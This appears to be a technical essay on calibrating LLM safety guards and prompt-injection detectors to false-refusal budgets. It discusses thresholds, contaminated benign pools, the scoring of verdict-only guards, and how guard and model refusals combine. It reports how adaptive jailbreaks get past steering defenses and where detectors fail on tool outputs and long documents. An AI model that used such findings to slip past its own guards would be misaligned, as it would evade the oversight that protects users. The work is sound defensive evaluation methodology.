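Mishra and colleagues later used 1,000 ShareGPT chats to set the threshold for a trained version of the monitor. Raising the threshold from 0.476 to 0.492 cut the share of those chats it flagged from 100% to zero. They also report that detection of their synthetic attacks rose from 90% to 100%. The two detection figures can't both describe the same monitor on the same attacks, because raising the threshold can't increase detection. The zero rate also needs checking on other chats, because they measured it on the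 same ones they used to set the threshold.

A threshold set on chat prompts can also be too high for other kinds of prompts. *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (Karne and Balaji, 2026) tested guards on instructions to kitchen robots, such as turning on a stove. Some instructions included a harmless reason and others a harmful one, with the harm implied, stated as a fact or announced as the goal. Llama Guard 3, WildGuard and Qwen3Guard, with thresholds set for 1% FPR on WildChat, flagged none of the 51 harmless versions, but they flagged at most 6% of those with implied harm.

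Karne and Balaji then reset the thresholds on 71 benign robot instructions from another source. Because the conformal rule needs at least 99 prompts for a 1% FPR limit, they let each guard flag one instruction, or 1.4%. For requests that stated the harm as a fact, the robot carried out the task without a flag from Qwen3Guard in 85% of runs. That figure fell to 19% when they let the guard flag two instructions. The 95% interval for the 85% figure ran from 5% to 98%, so we can learn almost nothing from this test about how well Qwen3Guard would work at a 1.4% FPR.

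The benign instructions didn't perfectly match the task either. At the threshold where Qwen3Guard flagged seven of the 71 benign instructions (10%), it flagged 13 of the 51 harmless versions (25%).

Agents that use tools give a guard another unfamiliar kind of text to read. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested fifteen prompt-injection detectors on what tools return to an agent, using two simulated environments called AgentDojo and τ-bench. Liu replayed the correct tool calls without any attack, so every output was harmless:

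| Harmless text flagged at the default threshold | Emails, web pages and software documentation | AgentDojo outputs | τ-bench outputs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ProtectAI v2 | 3.8% | 30.1% | 66.9% |
| Prismor | 57.7% | 6.5% | 46.2% |
| Qualifire Sentinel | 18.2% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Horizon-Labs | 1.1% | 0.0% | 0.7% |

Detectors' false-positive rates on ordinary text didn't predict their rates on tool outputs. A buyer who calibrated on emails would make ProtectAI v2 far too strict for an agent and Qualifire Sentinel too lenient. But the detectors ranked fairly similarly by false-positive rate in the two agent environments, which suggests that calibration data from a similar system can help.

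Formatting accounts for some of the difference. Another detector, PIGuard, gave its highest score to a short message confirming a password change. When Liu removed the field names from AgentDojo outputs, PIGuard's FPR fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, while its detection rate hardly changed. Calibration data should therefore have the same formatting as the text the guard will read, and developers should recheck the threshold whenever they change that formatting.

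### The test set and the training set

Liu set each detector's threshold to give a 1% FPR on the same benign data used to test it. This favors the detectors, as Liu acknowledges, because a deployer has to choose the threshold before seeing the data. Liu doesn't estimate the size of the advantage, but the results for PIGuard show that it can be large.

At a threshold of 0.5, PIGuard flagged 0.2% of harmless inputs on BIPIA, a benchmark that plants injections in emails, tables and code, and 20.0% of harmless outputs on AgentDojo. Flagging 1% of harmless inputs on BIPIA would require a threshold of 0.5 or lower, so PIGuard calibrated there for a 1% FPR would block at least a fifth of AgentDojo's harmless outputs. Liu's method avoids this by setting a new threshold for each benchmark.

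Even with a separate threshold for each benchmark, PIGuard caught 95.1% of the injections in BIPIA and 2.1% of those in AgentDojo. Liu searched PIGuard's published training data and found 1,116 BIPIA inputs, including 31% of the benchmark's clean emails and 22% of its clean code examples, but none of the attacks used in the test. Training on a benchmark's harmless text can still help a detector at a fixed FPR, because the detector can learn to give that text low scores, which allows a lower threshold that catches more attacks. Liu's results don't separate this effect from the benefit of training on similar attacks.

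Training on an attack's wording seems to matter less. PIGuard's training data also contained 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu planted in τ-bench, but only as short prompts. It caught 52.1% of the tool outputs containing those 53 instructions and 55.8% of the outputs containing the other nine. Horizon-Labs led on both agent benchmarks, catching 82.2% and 100% of injections at 1% FPR, and Liu found no overlap between its training data and either benchmark. Its developers had trained it on injections planted in documents and tool responses. Liu concludes that detectors work best on text in the same form as their training data.

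The search found only exact copies, so the true overlap could be larger. Most developers don't publish enough for even that check. A tester who doesn't know a guard's training data can reduce the risk of overlap by calibrating and testing with prompts that users sent after the guard's release.

### Harmful prompts in a benign pool

A good guard gives high scores to the harmful requests in logged traffic. If the tester has labeled those requests benign, they count toward the allowed false refusals and push the threshold up. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) describes the same effect in outlier detectors, whose actual false-positive rate often falls well below the target when the calibration set contains hidden outliers.

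Suppose a share ε of the pool is harmful, and the guard flags a share t of those prompts and a share f of the benign ones. A threshold that flags a share α of the whole pool gives

(1 − ε)f + εt = α, or f = (α − εt)/(1 − ε).

Suppose each guard's threshold is set to flag 1% of a pool assumed to be benign, but 0.5% of the prompts in it are harmful. A guard that catches 80% of the harmful prompts has a true FPR of about 0.6%, while a worse guard that catches 20% of them has a true FPR of about 0.9%. Both appear to have an FPR of 1%, so the comparison understates the better guard's advantage by holding it to a lower true FPR.

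Because f can't be negative, the formula also limits the detection rate t to at most α/ε. If the pool contains more harmful prompts than the budget allows the guard to flag, even a perfect guard has to let some through.

Public logs can easily reach that point. *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (2026) pooled 803,108 opening prompts from WildChat, LMSYS-Chat-1M, ToxicChat and two other collections. Removing the prompts that the collections had marked as toxic left about 787,000. Two language models then judged every remaining prompt, and a third settled disagreements. This panel kept 754,707, so about 4.1% of the 787,000 were unsafe by its standard. A guard calibrated to flag 1% of the 787,000 could flag at most about 24% of those unsafe prompts. The effect would be smaller for a guard with a narrower definition of harm, which would pass some of them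 anyway.

Cleaning can remove too many prompts. The same researchers used a stricter judge to build a pool of 560,144 clearly benign prompts, without mild profanity or role-play templates. This suited their experiment because they wanted to be sure that an attack had caused any false refusals they saw. They warn that real traffic may contain borderline prompts, so their FPRs are a lower bound. A deployer who set a threshold on such a pool would refuse too many real users.

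Cleaning the pool with one of the guards in the comparison is also a mistake, because it removes the benign prompts that guard wrongly flags but keeps those that only the other guards wrongly flag. It is fairer to have people check each guard's highest-scoring prompts without knowing which guard scored them. With 10,000 prompts and a 1% budget, they can read down each guard's list until they have found 101 benign prompts, then set the threshold at the score of the 101st. This takes a few hours per guard, and they can skip the rest of the list because it doesn't affect the threshold.

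### Groups with high refusal rates, and changes over time

A guard can meet its budget on average and still refuse one group of users constantly. Suppose 50 of 10,000 benign prompts come from biologists:

| Invented example | Prompts | Flagged | FPR |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Biologists | 50 | 20 | 40% |
| Everyone else | 9,950 | 80 | 0.8% |
| Total | 10,000 | 100 | 1% |

A second guard that flagged 1% of both groups would have the same overall FPR. Biologists would find the first guard useless, but the two would count as equally strict in a comparison matched on overall FPR.

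False positives cluster by subject. In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025) paired 417 harmful prompts with harmless ones on the same topics. The six filters they tested flagged between 5% and 100% of the harmless prompts, most often those related to physical harm, followed by privacy and sexual content. One wrongly flagged prompt was a request for a tutorial on how bomb technology had evolved, which a historian might make. Shire and Kim's tests on harmless prompts about security suggest that security staff can have similar trouble.

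A random sample of traffic contains too few prompts from small groups to measure their FPRs well. If a defense flags 20 of a group's 50 benign prompts, the 95% confidence interval for that group's FPR runs from 26% to 55%. A tester can collect several hundred extra prompts from each group that matters and report each group's FPR separately. The extra prompts should stay out of the calibration set because they would give the group more weight than it has in real traffic. A deployer can also set a separate threshold for a group, such as a laboratory's verified accounts, but not for anyone who merely claims to be a biologist.

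Traffic also changes over time. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) tests a classifier trained on one month of data against later months, with benign prompts from WildChat for the same period. The scores drifted fairly slowly, but the classifier eventually became ineffective as jailbreaks changed. Benign prompts change too, for instance when a product starts to accept uploaded files, and the old threshold may then no longer meet the budget. Testers can check for this by setting thresholds on one month's traffic and measuring the realized FPR on a later month's, rather than splitting the same logs at random, which would hide the problem.

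After deployment, the share of prompts the guard flags is a useful warning sign that needs no labels. A sudden rise could mean a wave of attacks or a change in what ordinary users ask, so someone has to read a sample of the flagged prompts to tell which. Resetting the threshold automatically on recent traffic would be risky, because during a wave of attacks the attack prompts would be counted as benign and raise the threshold when the guard was most needed.

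### Hard-benign prompts or real traffic?

There are still good reasons to set the threshold on hard-benign prompts. Ordinary traffic contains so few difficult requests that a guard can refuse most of them and stay within a 1% false-refusal limit. Those refusals would affect people with a legitimate need to ask about drugs or weapons. Hard-benign sets are also public, so every developer can use the same ones, and they produce more false positives per prompt, which makes differences between guards easier to measure.

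A false-refusal rate on a set of hard benign prompts can't be converted into the rate users would see. A defense held to a 1% limit on XSTest might refuse almost nothing benign in ordinary traffic but miss many attacks. Zhang and colleagues allowed false-refusal rates of 35% or more on OR-Bench's hard set, which makes sense for that set but would be far too high a limit for a public chatbot.

Developers can also train a guard to do well on these sets without making it better at recognizing harm. Karne trained Qwen3Guard on harmful requests in both blunt and indirect wording, which improved its detection on other benchmarks but caused more false positives. Adding harmless prompts from OR-Bench to the training data eliminated the detection gains. According to Karne, this happened because the guard had learned to treat indirect wording as a sign of harmlessness.

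For most comparisons, it is better to set the threshold on real traffic and also report the FPR on a hard-benign set at the same threshold. The FPR on real traffic estimates how often users will meet a false refusal, while the FPR on the hard-benign set measures how often the guard refuses the most difficult benign requests. Both are needed because guards with the same FPR on WildChat can have very different FPRs on XSTest.

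A deployer who can't accept a high false-positive rate on difficult prompts can set a second false-positive budget for them before the test. If a threshold of 0.82 keeps false positives within 1% on ordinary traffic and 0.90 keeps them within 20% on XSTest, the guard should run at 0.90 to meet both budgets. It will flag less than 1% of ordinary traffic at that threshold, and the tester should measure its attack detection there too.

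## How can a defense with no adjustable threshold be compared?

A safety prompt or a retrained model has no threshold, and some guards return only "safe" or "unsafe". Each of these defenses has a single operating point, at a false-refusal rate that its developer may not have chosen. A tester can look for a hidden score, vary some other setting, or leave the defense unchanged and adjust the other defenses to match its false-refusal rate.

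A defense with no obvious threshold may still produce a score that can be given one. Candogan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models*, drew ROC curves for several defenses but left out LLM Self Defense, which asks a model whether its own answer is harmful. They saw no way to set its false positive rate. Zhang, Zhang and Foerster (2024), in *PARDEN, Can You Repeat That?*, had already drawn a curve for the same self-check, using how strongly the model favored "Yes" over "No" as the score.

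### Reading the probability of the verdict

If a guard is a language model, the probability it gives to the verdict "unsafe" can serve as its score, as in the tests by Chegini and colleagues. *TWGuard* (2026) reads that probability from the first token (word or word fragment) that the guard writes. This works only if the verdict comes first. *Unread or Unenforced?* (2026) describes a guard that writes two line breaks before its verdict, so reading the first position gave a block rate of zero even though the guard blocks almost everything. A simple check is whether the probabilities of the two verdicts add up to nearly one.

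It is better to save the log-odds than the probability:

log-odds = log p(unsafe) − log p(safe)

Log-odds and probabilities put prompts in the same order, but log-odds of 10 and 20 both become 1.000 when converted to probabilities and rounded to three decimals. With a strict false-refusal budget, the threshold may lie between those two log-odds values.

Commercial interfaces often return probabilities for only the most likely tokens, such as the top 20 in the case *Auditing the Judge* (2026) examines. If the losing verdict isn't among them, the tester knows only that its probability is small. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) requested the top 100 tokens, but one verdict was still missing for 84–99% of scores on the model Gemma. In a check of 120 cases, the missing verdict typically had a probability of about one in ten billion, so the model's verdicts really were almost binary.

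Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, found the same problem in a guard that writes out its reasoning before judging text and images. The guard gave scores of 0 or 1 in 99.8% of cases, and at 1% FPR its recall fell to about a tenth of its usual level. A guard that normally caught 80% of harmful texts would then catch about 8%. Chegini and colleagues traced the same polarization to reasoning.

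Na's own guard, ResponseGuard, condenses the request, response and image into one list of numbers and compares that list with learned reference points for safe and harmful content. It returns a smoothly varying score without generating any text. The two guards had similar F1 scores on harmful responses (77.3 for ResponseGuard and 76.6 for the reasoning guard), so F1 doesn't show how their output scores differ. A smooth score lets a tester set a 1% false-refusal budget, but it doesn't guarantee good detection at that budget. When ResponseGuard rechecked answers after every sentence at a threshold of 0.5, it interrupted 28.5% of benign answers, so a 1% budget would need a much stricter threshold.

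### Counting votes over repeated runs

If a guard returns only a label and its answers vary between runs, a tester can run it many times on the same input and use the share of "unsafe" answers as the score. For a guard that doesn't reason before answering, this share estimates the probability of an "unsafe" verdict, but takes more compute than reading that probability directly.

Votes are also coarse, since 16 runs allow only 17 possible scores. Suppose a guard answers "unsafe" 99% of the time for one prompt and 99.9% of the time for another. The probability that all 16 runs answer "unsafe" is 85% for the first prompt and 98% for the second, so the two will usually get the same score.

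*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026), which tests ways to find errors in mathematical proofs, shows that a threshold can end up too high to reject anything. The researchers collected 16 votes on each of 100 correct proofs and set a threshold for a 5% budget. At least two of these proofs had received 16 votes for rejection, so the rule became "reject if more than 16 vote to reject", and it caught none of 58 flawed proofs. A second method, which first proposed specific errors and then took 16 votes on each one, caught 45 of the 58 and rejected two of 50 correct proofs.

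Voting would probably not help much with Na's reasoning guard. When Na had it reason about the same text twice, the two verdicts agreed 97.5% of the time, so most votes would be nearly unanimous.

A tester can also sample continuations of a model's answer instead of verdicts. *ProbGuard* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) samples ways an answer might continue after its first few tokens and estimates the probability that the continuation is unsafe.

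### PARDEN and other graded tests

PARDEN replaces the question "Is this harmful?" with a task that a model can complete to varying degrees. After the model answers a user, PARDEN puts the answer in a new prompt and asks the model to repeat it. Zhang, Zhang and Foerster reasoned that safety training teaches models to avoid writing harmful text, but not to classify it. A safety-trained model should therefore copy a harmless answer and refuse to copy a harmful one.

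PARDEN compares the copy with the original using BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences developed for machine translation. A perfect copy scores 1. On Llama 2, the average score was 0.95 for harmless answers and 0.44 for harmful ones. PARDEN flags an answer if its score is below a cut-off, and moving the cut-off gives a full ROC curve.

| Llama 2 | AUROC | FPR at 90% detection |
|---|---:|---:|
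| PARDEN | 0.958 | 2.0% |
| Self-check, scored by log-odds | 0.922 | 24.8% |
| Perplexity filter | 0.660 | 64.5% |

These results compare false positive rates at a fixed detection rate, whereas a false-refusal budget would fix the false positive rate. They show that PARDEN catches 90% of harmful answers at about 2% FPR, but not how many it catches at 1%. The perplexity filter's result is less comparable because that filter reads prompts, while the other two defenses read answers.

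PARDEN's false-positive rate may also overstate how often it wrongly refuses. When PARDEN flags an answer, it shows the user the model's copy instead of the original. If the model only made copying errors, the user gets a slightly faulty answer rather than a refusal.

The score is useful only if the model refuses to copy harmful text. With Mistral-7B, which the researchers describe as not safety-aligned, reaching 90% detection required flagging every benign answer in four of five tests.

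A model's stated confidence is also a graded score, but it is too coarse to work well at low false-positive rates (FPRs). Chegini and colleagues tested the reasoning model QwQ-32B with its reasoning turned off. At 1% FPR, it caught 10.0% of unsafe texts when they used its stated confidence as the score and 30.6% when they used token probabilities.

In *FlexGuard*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) instead train a guard to score severity from 0 to 100. They argue that the probability a guard assigns to its verdict is a poor substitute for severity. When they reset each existing guard's threshold for strict, moderate and loose definitions of harm, Qwen3Guard's F1 on prompts still fell by 19.2% from the strict definition to the loose one. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because half of their test items are unsafe under the strict definition and only a quarter under the loose one. That change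 alone would lower the F1 of a guard with 90% recall and a 10% false-positive rate from 0.90 to 0.82.

### Varying a setting inside the defense

Some defenses steer the model by changing its activations with adjustable strength as it writes. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that stronger steering increased refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts. Some kinds of steering reached their maximum effect at much lower strengths than others, but all behaved almost identically at high strength. Testers should therefore compare steering methods at equal false-refusal rates rather than equal strengths.

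A sweep can also reach strengths at which the model's text becomes incoherent, as happened in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026). The incoherence raised measured attack success and lowered measured false refusals, although the model wasn't complying with attacks. At the highest strength that kept the text coherent, steering refused 46.3% of harmless but difficult prompts. When the same detector triggered a standard refusal message instead, the refusal rate was 47.5% and attack success was the same, so steering had no clear advantage.

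A developer can adjust a trained defense by changing the mix of its training data. Candogan and colleagues trained a small classifier on the probabilities of the first five tokens of a model's answer. On Vicuna, it wrongly flagged 67.6% of harmless coding prompts, but only 8.6% after they added 200 examples each of coding and multiple-choice prompts to its training data. Increasing the number of attack examples from one to 200 per type raised detection from 76% to 94% and halved false positives. Because more data can improve both rates at once, a developer who wants to trade detection against false positives would keep the amount of data fixed and vary the ratio of harmful to harmless examples.

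Adding perturbed copies in a defense like SmoothLLM can improve both the false-refusal rate and the detection rate, so the number of copies doesn't trade one against the other. For example, say each copy of a harmless prompt has a 30% chance of a refusal, each copy of an attack has a 70% chance, and the defense follows the majority. If the copies are independent, going from one copy to 11 lowers false refusals from 30% to 8% and raises detection from 70% to 92%. The share of votes needed for a refusal does control the tradeoff, because raising it lowers both false refusals and detection.

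How replies are judged can matter more than either setting. Candogan and colleagues first ran SmoothLLM with a search for phrases such as "I cannot" to identify refusals. On Llama 2, one version flagged 57.8% of ordinary instructions. When Llama Guard judged the replies instead, the same version flagged none and detected jailbreaks as well or better.

The wordings of a safety prompt have no natural order, so a tester can only try a list of them. *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026) compares 15 wordings of a safety question. Using training data to choose the best wording for each false-positive rate worked better than averaging all 15 scores at rates of 1% and 5%, but not at 10%. As with thresholds, the final test needs data that wasn't used to make the choice.

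### Each setting needs its own attacks

A tester who changes only a guard's threshold can reuse saved attack results. But changing a steering strength, a safety prompt or the training data changes the model's answers, so each setting is effectively a different defense.

Reusing the same attack prompts isn't enough either, as *BarrierSteer* (2026) shows. This defense learns a boundary between safe and unsafe activations and pushes the model back when it crosses. The researchers tested several strengths on Qwen2-1.5B against a fixed set of attacks and against one that adapts to the defended model:

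| Steering strength | Fixed attacks succeed | Adaptive attack succeeds | Harmless XSTest prompts refused |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No defense | 23.9% | 62.0% | 27.6% |
| 0.001 | 0.2% | 56.8% | 28.0% |
| 0.01 | 0.7% | 24.8% | 29.4% |
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 12.7% | 60.1% |
| 0.3 | 0.0% | 1.3% | 69.7% |
| 1.0 | 0.0% | 2.7% | 76.9% |

A tester who used only the fixed attacks would choose a strength of 0.001, which seems to stop nearly all of them with almost no downside. That strength does little against the adaptive attack, probably in part because the defense's training data came from the same methods as the fixed attacks.

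The strength doesn't determine the false-refusal rate either. At a strength of 0.1, the rate had a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points across five runs, so a tester has to measure the rate for each trained copy.

*Constitutional adapters* (2026) tests every strength of its steering methods on six jailbreaks and two sets of harmless prompts, which is thorough but takes a lot of compute. For a matched comparison, a tester can first measure false refusals at every setting, which takes little compute, and then attack only the settings closest to the chosen false-refusal rate. An adaptive attack should also be rerun after a guard's threshold changes, because the attacker now has a different target.

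### Matching rivals to the fixed defense

If nothing about a defense can be varied, every adjustable rival can instead be tuned to match its false-refusal rate. Hu and colleagues did this when they tuned Gradient Cuff to match Self-Reminder's rate. The rest of the comparison is unchanged.

The fixed defense's false-refusal rate is an estimate. If it refuses 20 of 1,000 harmless prompts, the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.2% to 3.1%. The tester can test each adjustable defense at false-refusal rates of 1.2%, 2% and 3.1%. If an adjustable defense stops more attacks than the fixed one even at 1.2%, its lead is very unlikely to come from mismatched false-refusal rates.

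Sometimes one defense is better on both rates and no matching is necessary. On Llama 2, the classifier that Candogan and colleagues built flagged 0.25% of ordinary instructions and caught almost every attack, while LLM Self Defense flagged 30.5% and did about as well against attacks. On Vicuna, the classifier caught 94% of attacks and LLM Self Defense about 17%, but the classifier flagged 12.5% of ordinary instructions and LLM Self Defense only 2.5%. Raising the classifier's threshold until it also flagged 2.5% would make the Vicuna comparison fair.

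When Zhang, Zhang and Foerster tested PARDEN on Claude 2.1, they could see only the text of the model's self-check verdicts, so they couldn't adjust the self-check and had to match PARDEN to it. In one test, PARDEN caught 90.0% of harmful answers and flagged six of 552 benign ones, while the self-check caught 69.2% and flagged 15. In another, PARDEN wasn't clearly better on both rates, so they set it to the self-check's detection rate of 76.65%. The two then effectively tied, with PARDEN flagging seven benign answers and the self-check six.

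A comparison of this kind applies only at the fixed defense's false-refusal rate. If that rate is 20%, the result may not help a buyer who can accept only 1%, and it doesn't show how well the fixed defense would do if its developer made it less strict. An adjustable guard also can't be used to rank two fixed defenses with different rates. If the guard beats one at 2% and loses to the other at 5%, either fixed defense could still be better at a common rate. Applying a fixed defense to a random share of requests would lower its rate, but an attacker could retry until a request skipped the defense.

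Some false-refusal rates also can't be matched by adding a guard, because a guard can only add refusals to those the model already makes. In the *BarrierSteer* tests, Ministral-8B refused 20.4% of XSTest's harmless prompts, and a version retrained with a method called Circuit Breaker refused 16.3%. No threshold on a guard in front of the original model would bring the rate down to 16.3%.

### The same defense on another model

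A fixed defense's false-refusal rate can change greatly when it protects a different model. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, tested eleven defenses on six open models. One of them, Self-Defend, has the model examine a request before answering it. Its results varied most:

| Self-Defend | Ordinary harmless requests refused | Harmless XSTest prompts refused | Harmful XSTest prompts accepted |
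|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama | 4.4% | 17.2% | 1.5% |
| Phi | 6.7% | 34.4% | 2.0% |
| Gemma | 14.6% | 53.2% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek | 29.9% | 21.6% | 8.5% |
| Qwen | 36.6% | 52.4% | 0.5% |
| Mistral | 67.7% | 80.8% | 1.0% |

The refusal columns count only full refusals, because the paper's figures for partial refusals seem to include full ones for some models but not others.

Self-Defend let through almost the same share of harmful prompts on Llama and Mistral, but it refused 4.4% of ordinary requests on Llama and 67.7% on Mistral. Without a defense, all six models refused between 1.6% and 2.8% of ordinary requests, so the differences between models come from how each one carries out the self-examination. A guard matched to Self-Defend would need to refuse the same share of ordinary requests as Self-Defend does on each model.

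A defense that doesn't rely on the model's judgment can behave more consistently across models. The perplexity filter in the same study refused 43–45% of ordinary requests on every model. It lowered the acceptance rate for harmful prompts by at most 3.5 percentage points, but such filters are meant to catch garbled attacks, and XSTest's prompts are plainly worded. Zhang, Chen and colleagues recommend rule-based filters like this one as often the safest default for general-purpose assistants, mainly because they take little compute and preserve accuracy on reasoning tests. That recommendation is hard to accept for a filter that refuses so many ordinary requests.

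## How are false refusals counted when several parts of a system can refuse?

Testers need to distinguish a guard's refusals from the model's, even though users don't care which one refused, because the two overlap. The model would also have refused some of the harmless prompts that a guard blocks, so adding the two false-refusal rates can count the same refusal twice.

### The guard's rate and the system's rate

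Suppose a guard reads each request before the model does. If it blocks a share g of benign requests, and the model refuses a share m of the benign requests that get past it, the system's false refusal rate is

f = g + (1 − g)m.

The model receives only the prompts that the guard passes, so m is multiplied by 1 − g. For the invented guard in the first section, g was 4% and the model refused 10 of the 960 prompts it received, so m was 1.04% and f was 5%.

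The value of m depends on the guard as well as the model. Suppose the model on its own refuses 30 of 1,000 benign prompts, and two guards each block 20:

| Invented example, 1,000 benign prompts | Guard C | Guard D |
|---|---:|---:|
| Guard blocks | 20 | 20 |
| Blocked prompts that the model would have refused | 15 | 1 |
| Guard passes, model refuses | 15 | 29 |
| Total refusals | 35 | 49 |
| g | 2.0% | 2.0% |
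| m | 1.5% | 3.0% |
| f | 3.5% | 4.9% |

Both guards have a false positive rate (FPR) of 2%, but C adds 5 false refusals to the model's 30 and D adds 19. They would count as equally strict in a comparison matched on FPR. Matching on f instead would let C run at a lower threshold and catch more attacks.

Without knowing the overlap, a tester knows only that f is between the larger of the two separate rates and their sum, here between 3% and 5%. To measure the overlap, the tester has to run the undefended model on every benign prompt, including those the guard blocks. *Blind, Not Weak* (Zhang et al.) separated the two kinds of refusal for ten pairs of guard and model. In every pair, the guard's blocks exceeded the net rise in refusals because the model's own refusals fell, by 4.5 to 41 percentage points.

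The more a guard's refusals overlap with the model's own, the fewer false refusals it adds, but the less it helps against attacks. Karne tested guards on 647 harmful requests, including indirectly worded versions. At 1% FPR, Llama Guard 3 flagged 26% of the indirect requests that the model refused and only 4% of those it answered. A guard that exactly copied the model's refusals would add no false refusals and prevent no further harm, whatever its own FPR and detection rate.

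### Absolute budgets and added refusals

An absolute budget limits f, the system's total false-refusal rate. A budget for added refusals limits f − m₀, where m₀ is the undefended model's false-refusal rate. The system with Guard C has a total rate of 3.5%, which is 0.5 percentage points higher than the undefended model's.

Subtracting the undefended model's refusal rate, m₀, doesn't change which of two defenses wins when both protect the same model, because the tester subtracts the same amount from each. It matters when the models differ. In *Blind, Not Weak*, undefended Qwen2.5-VL refused 25.8% of OR-Bench's hard prompts, and undefended InternVL3 refused 59.8%. With Llama Guard 3 in front, the totals were 29.0% and 59.3%. The guard added about three points on Qwen2.5-VL and nothing measurable on InternVL3, even though the totals make it look twice as strict on InternVL3.

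Since a guard can't undo the model's refusals, f can't fall below m₀. No guard could bring InternVL3 within a 50% budget on those hard-benign prompts. The same problem occurs with ordinary harmless requests. All six undefended models in *When LLM Defenses Backfire* refused more than 1% of them, so a 1% absolute budget would rule out every guard on all six. A tester can then choose another model or set the budget as a limit on the refusals the guard adds.

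Zhang and colleagues use the total false-refusal rate as their main measure because it is what users experience. That is the right measure for a company choosing a whole system, but it is fairer to judge a guard by the false refusals it adds, because the guard's developer has no control over the model.

The added rate can mislead when a defense retrains the model. Suppose the original model and the retrained one each refuse 30 benign prompts, but only ten of those prompts are the same. The added rate is zero, even though 20 prompts are newly refused and 20 are newly answered. A tester should count these two groups separately.

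Papers don't always make clear whether a figure is the total refusal rate or only the refusals that the classifiers add. Cunningham and colleagues say that Anthropic's 2025 classifiers had "a refusal rate of 0.38% on production traffic". *Exstill* (2026), a paper on processor design, describes the same figure as a 0.38% absolute rise in refusals, which would make the total rate higher. The newer system's 0.05% is the share of queries that its classifiers flagged. The model might have refused some of those anyway, so the added rate is at most 0.05%. If the older figure is also an added rate, comparing the two doesn't exaggerate the improvement.

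### Which part refused?

Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, measured how many of a defended system's refusals come from its guard. When the guard blocks a request, the system returns a fixed message without querying the model. The tester knows this message and counts the guard's blocks by counting exact copies of it. A search for similar wording would also count some of the model's own refusals as blocks. An automated judge then counts refusals among the remaining replies. Both counts use saved replies, so neither needs new queries to the model.

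The researchers put WildGuard, which reads only text, in front of two models that also read images. They sent 100 harmful requests in each test and calculated the guard's share as its blocks divided by all refusals:

| What the guard reads | Guard blocks | Model refusals | Guard's share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Placeholder text, with the request in an image | 0 | All | 0% |
| The disguised request, as the attacker sends it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
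| The plain request behind the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

Only the top two settings can occur in a deployed system. In the bottom one, the tester gave the guard a plain version of the request, which a real defender wouldn't have, and attack success fell from 25–48% to 1%. This mistake is easy to make because one widely used benchmark stores the plain request next to the text the attacker sends, without marking which is which. The researchers checked four other teams' test code and found no published result that this mistake had inflated.

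The researchers devised the analysis after collecting the data, which makes it more likely that the pattern arose by chance. But they then registered their predictions and confirmed them on 20 new combinations of models, guards and conditions.

The guard's share of a system's refusals doesn't measure how much harm the guard prevents. When the requests were plain text, WildGuard blocked all 100 on both InternVL3 and Pixtral, so its share was 100% on each. Attack success fell from 45% to zero on Pixtral but only from 5% to zero on InternVL3, which would have refused most of the requests without the guard. A system where the guard's share is 0% may still be safe, because the model may refuse nearly all harmful requests by itself.

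These shares come from harmful requests, so they don't show which part of the system causes false refusals. To find that out, the tester has to make the same count on benign prompts. WildGuard blocked 13 of 100 ordinary benign prompts when they were text and none when they were images. A tester who pooled the two would report an FPR of 6.5%, which is lower than the 13% for text only because the guard couldn't read the images. Testers should therefore report separate FPRs for text and images.

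A hosted model can add a third source of refusals, the provider's own filter, which may return an empty reply. Zhang and colleagues count empty replies as refusals. A tester who drops them as errors will get a lower false refusal rate.

### Long documents

Some detectors score a document in short overlapping pieces, called windows, and flag the whole document if any window scores above the threshold. If each benign window has a probability p of a false flag, and the windows are independent, all N windows pass with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. The document's FPR is then

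1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

*Defusing Explosive Prompts* (Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from its detector for instructions hidden in documents. The detector uses 15-word windows, with a new one starting every five words. A 2,000-word document with a planted instruction has 402 windows, so at p = 1% the formula gives a document-level rate of 98%.

They also measured how often the detector flagged benign documents at a fixed threshold of 0.5. The last column below applies the formula with p = 3.3%, the value implied by the 20-word documents:

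| Words | Windows | Benign documents flagged | Formula |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 | 2 | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| 100 | 18 | 30.6% | 45% |
| 500 | 98 | 85.6% | 96% |
| 2,000 | 398 | 100% | 100% |

The real rate rose more slowly than the formula predicts, probably because neighboring windows share 10 of their 15 words and tend to get similar scores. The detector still ranked documents well at every length, with an AUROC of at least 0.997, so the problem was the fixed threshold. With the threshold set for a 5% FPR on emails, the detector flagged 84% of full-length government reports, which averaged 1,335 windows.

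To keep a document's FPR at α, the formula can be turned around:

p = 1 − (1 − α)^(1/N).

For a 1% budget and 402 windows, p is 0.0025%, or one false flag in 40,000 windows. Setting the threshold on whole documents is easier. The tester takes the highest window score from each benign document and applies the conformal rule to those scores, which works even if the windows aren't independent. The benign documents need to be about as long as those the detector will read, unless the tester sets a separate threshold for each range of lengths.

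A classifier that monitors a reply as the model writes it has the same problem, since it may make a new decision after every token. Cunningham and colleagues average their probe's score over 16 consecutive tokens during training and use a running average in deployment, which makes one token with an unusually high score less likely to block the whole exchange.

### Conversations and several guards

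If a guard wrongly flags 1% of benign prompts, and each flag is independent of the others, a 20-prompt conversation has an 18% chance of at least one false flag. The true figure is usually lower because false flags cluster. A nurse's questions about overdoses, for example, may set off several in one conversation, so fewer conversations are affected overall.

When a flag ends the conversation, it makes sense to count false refusals per conversation. In their tests of Conf-Guard, Zhang and colleagues define the false refusal rate as the share of benign conversations that the guard halts, and compare classifiers at a 5% rate.

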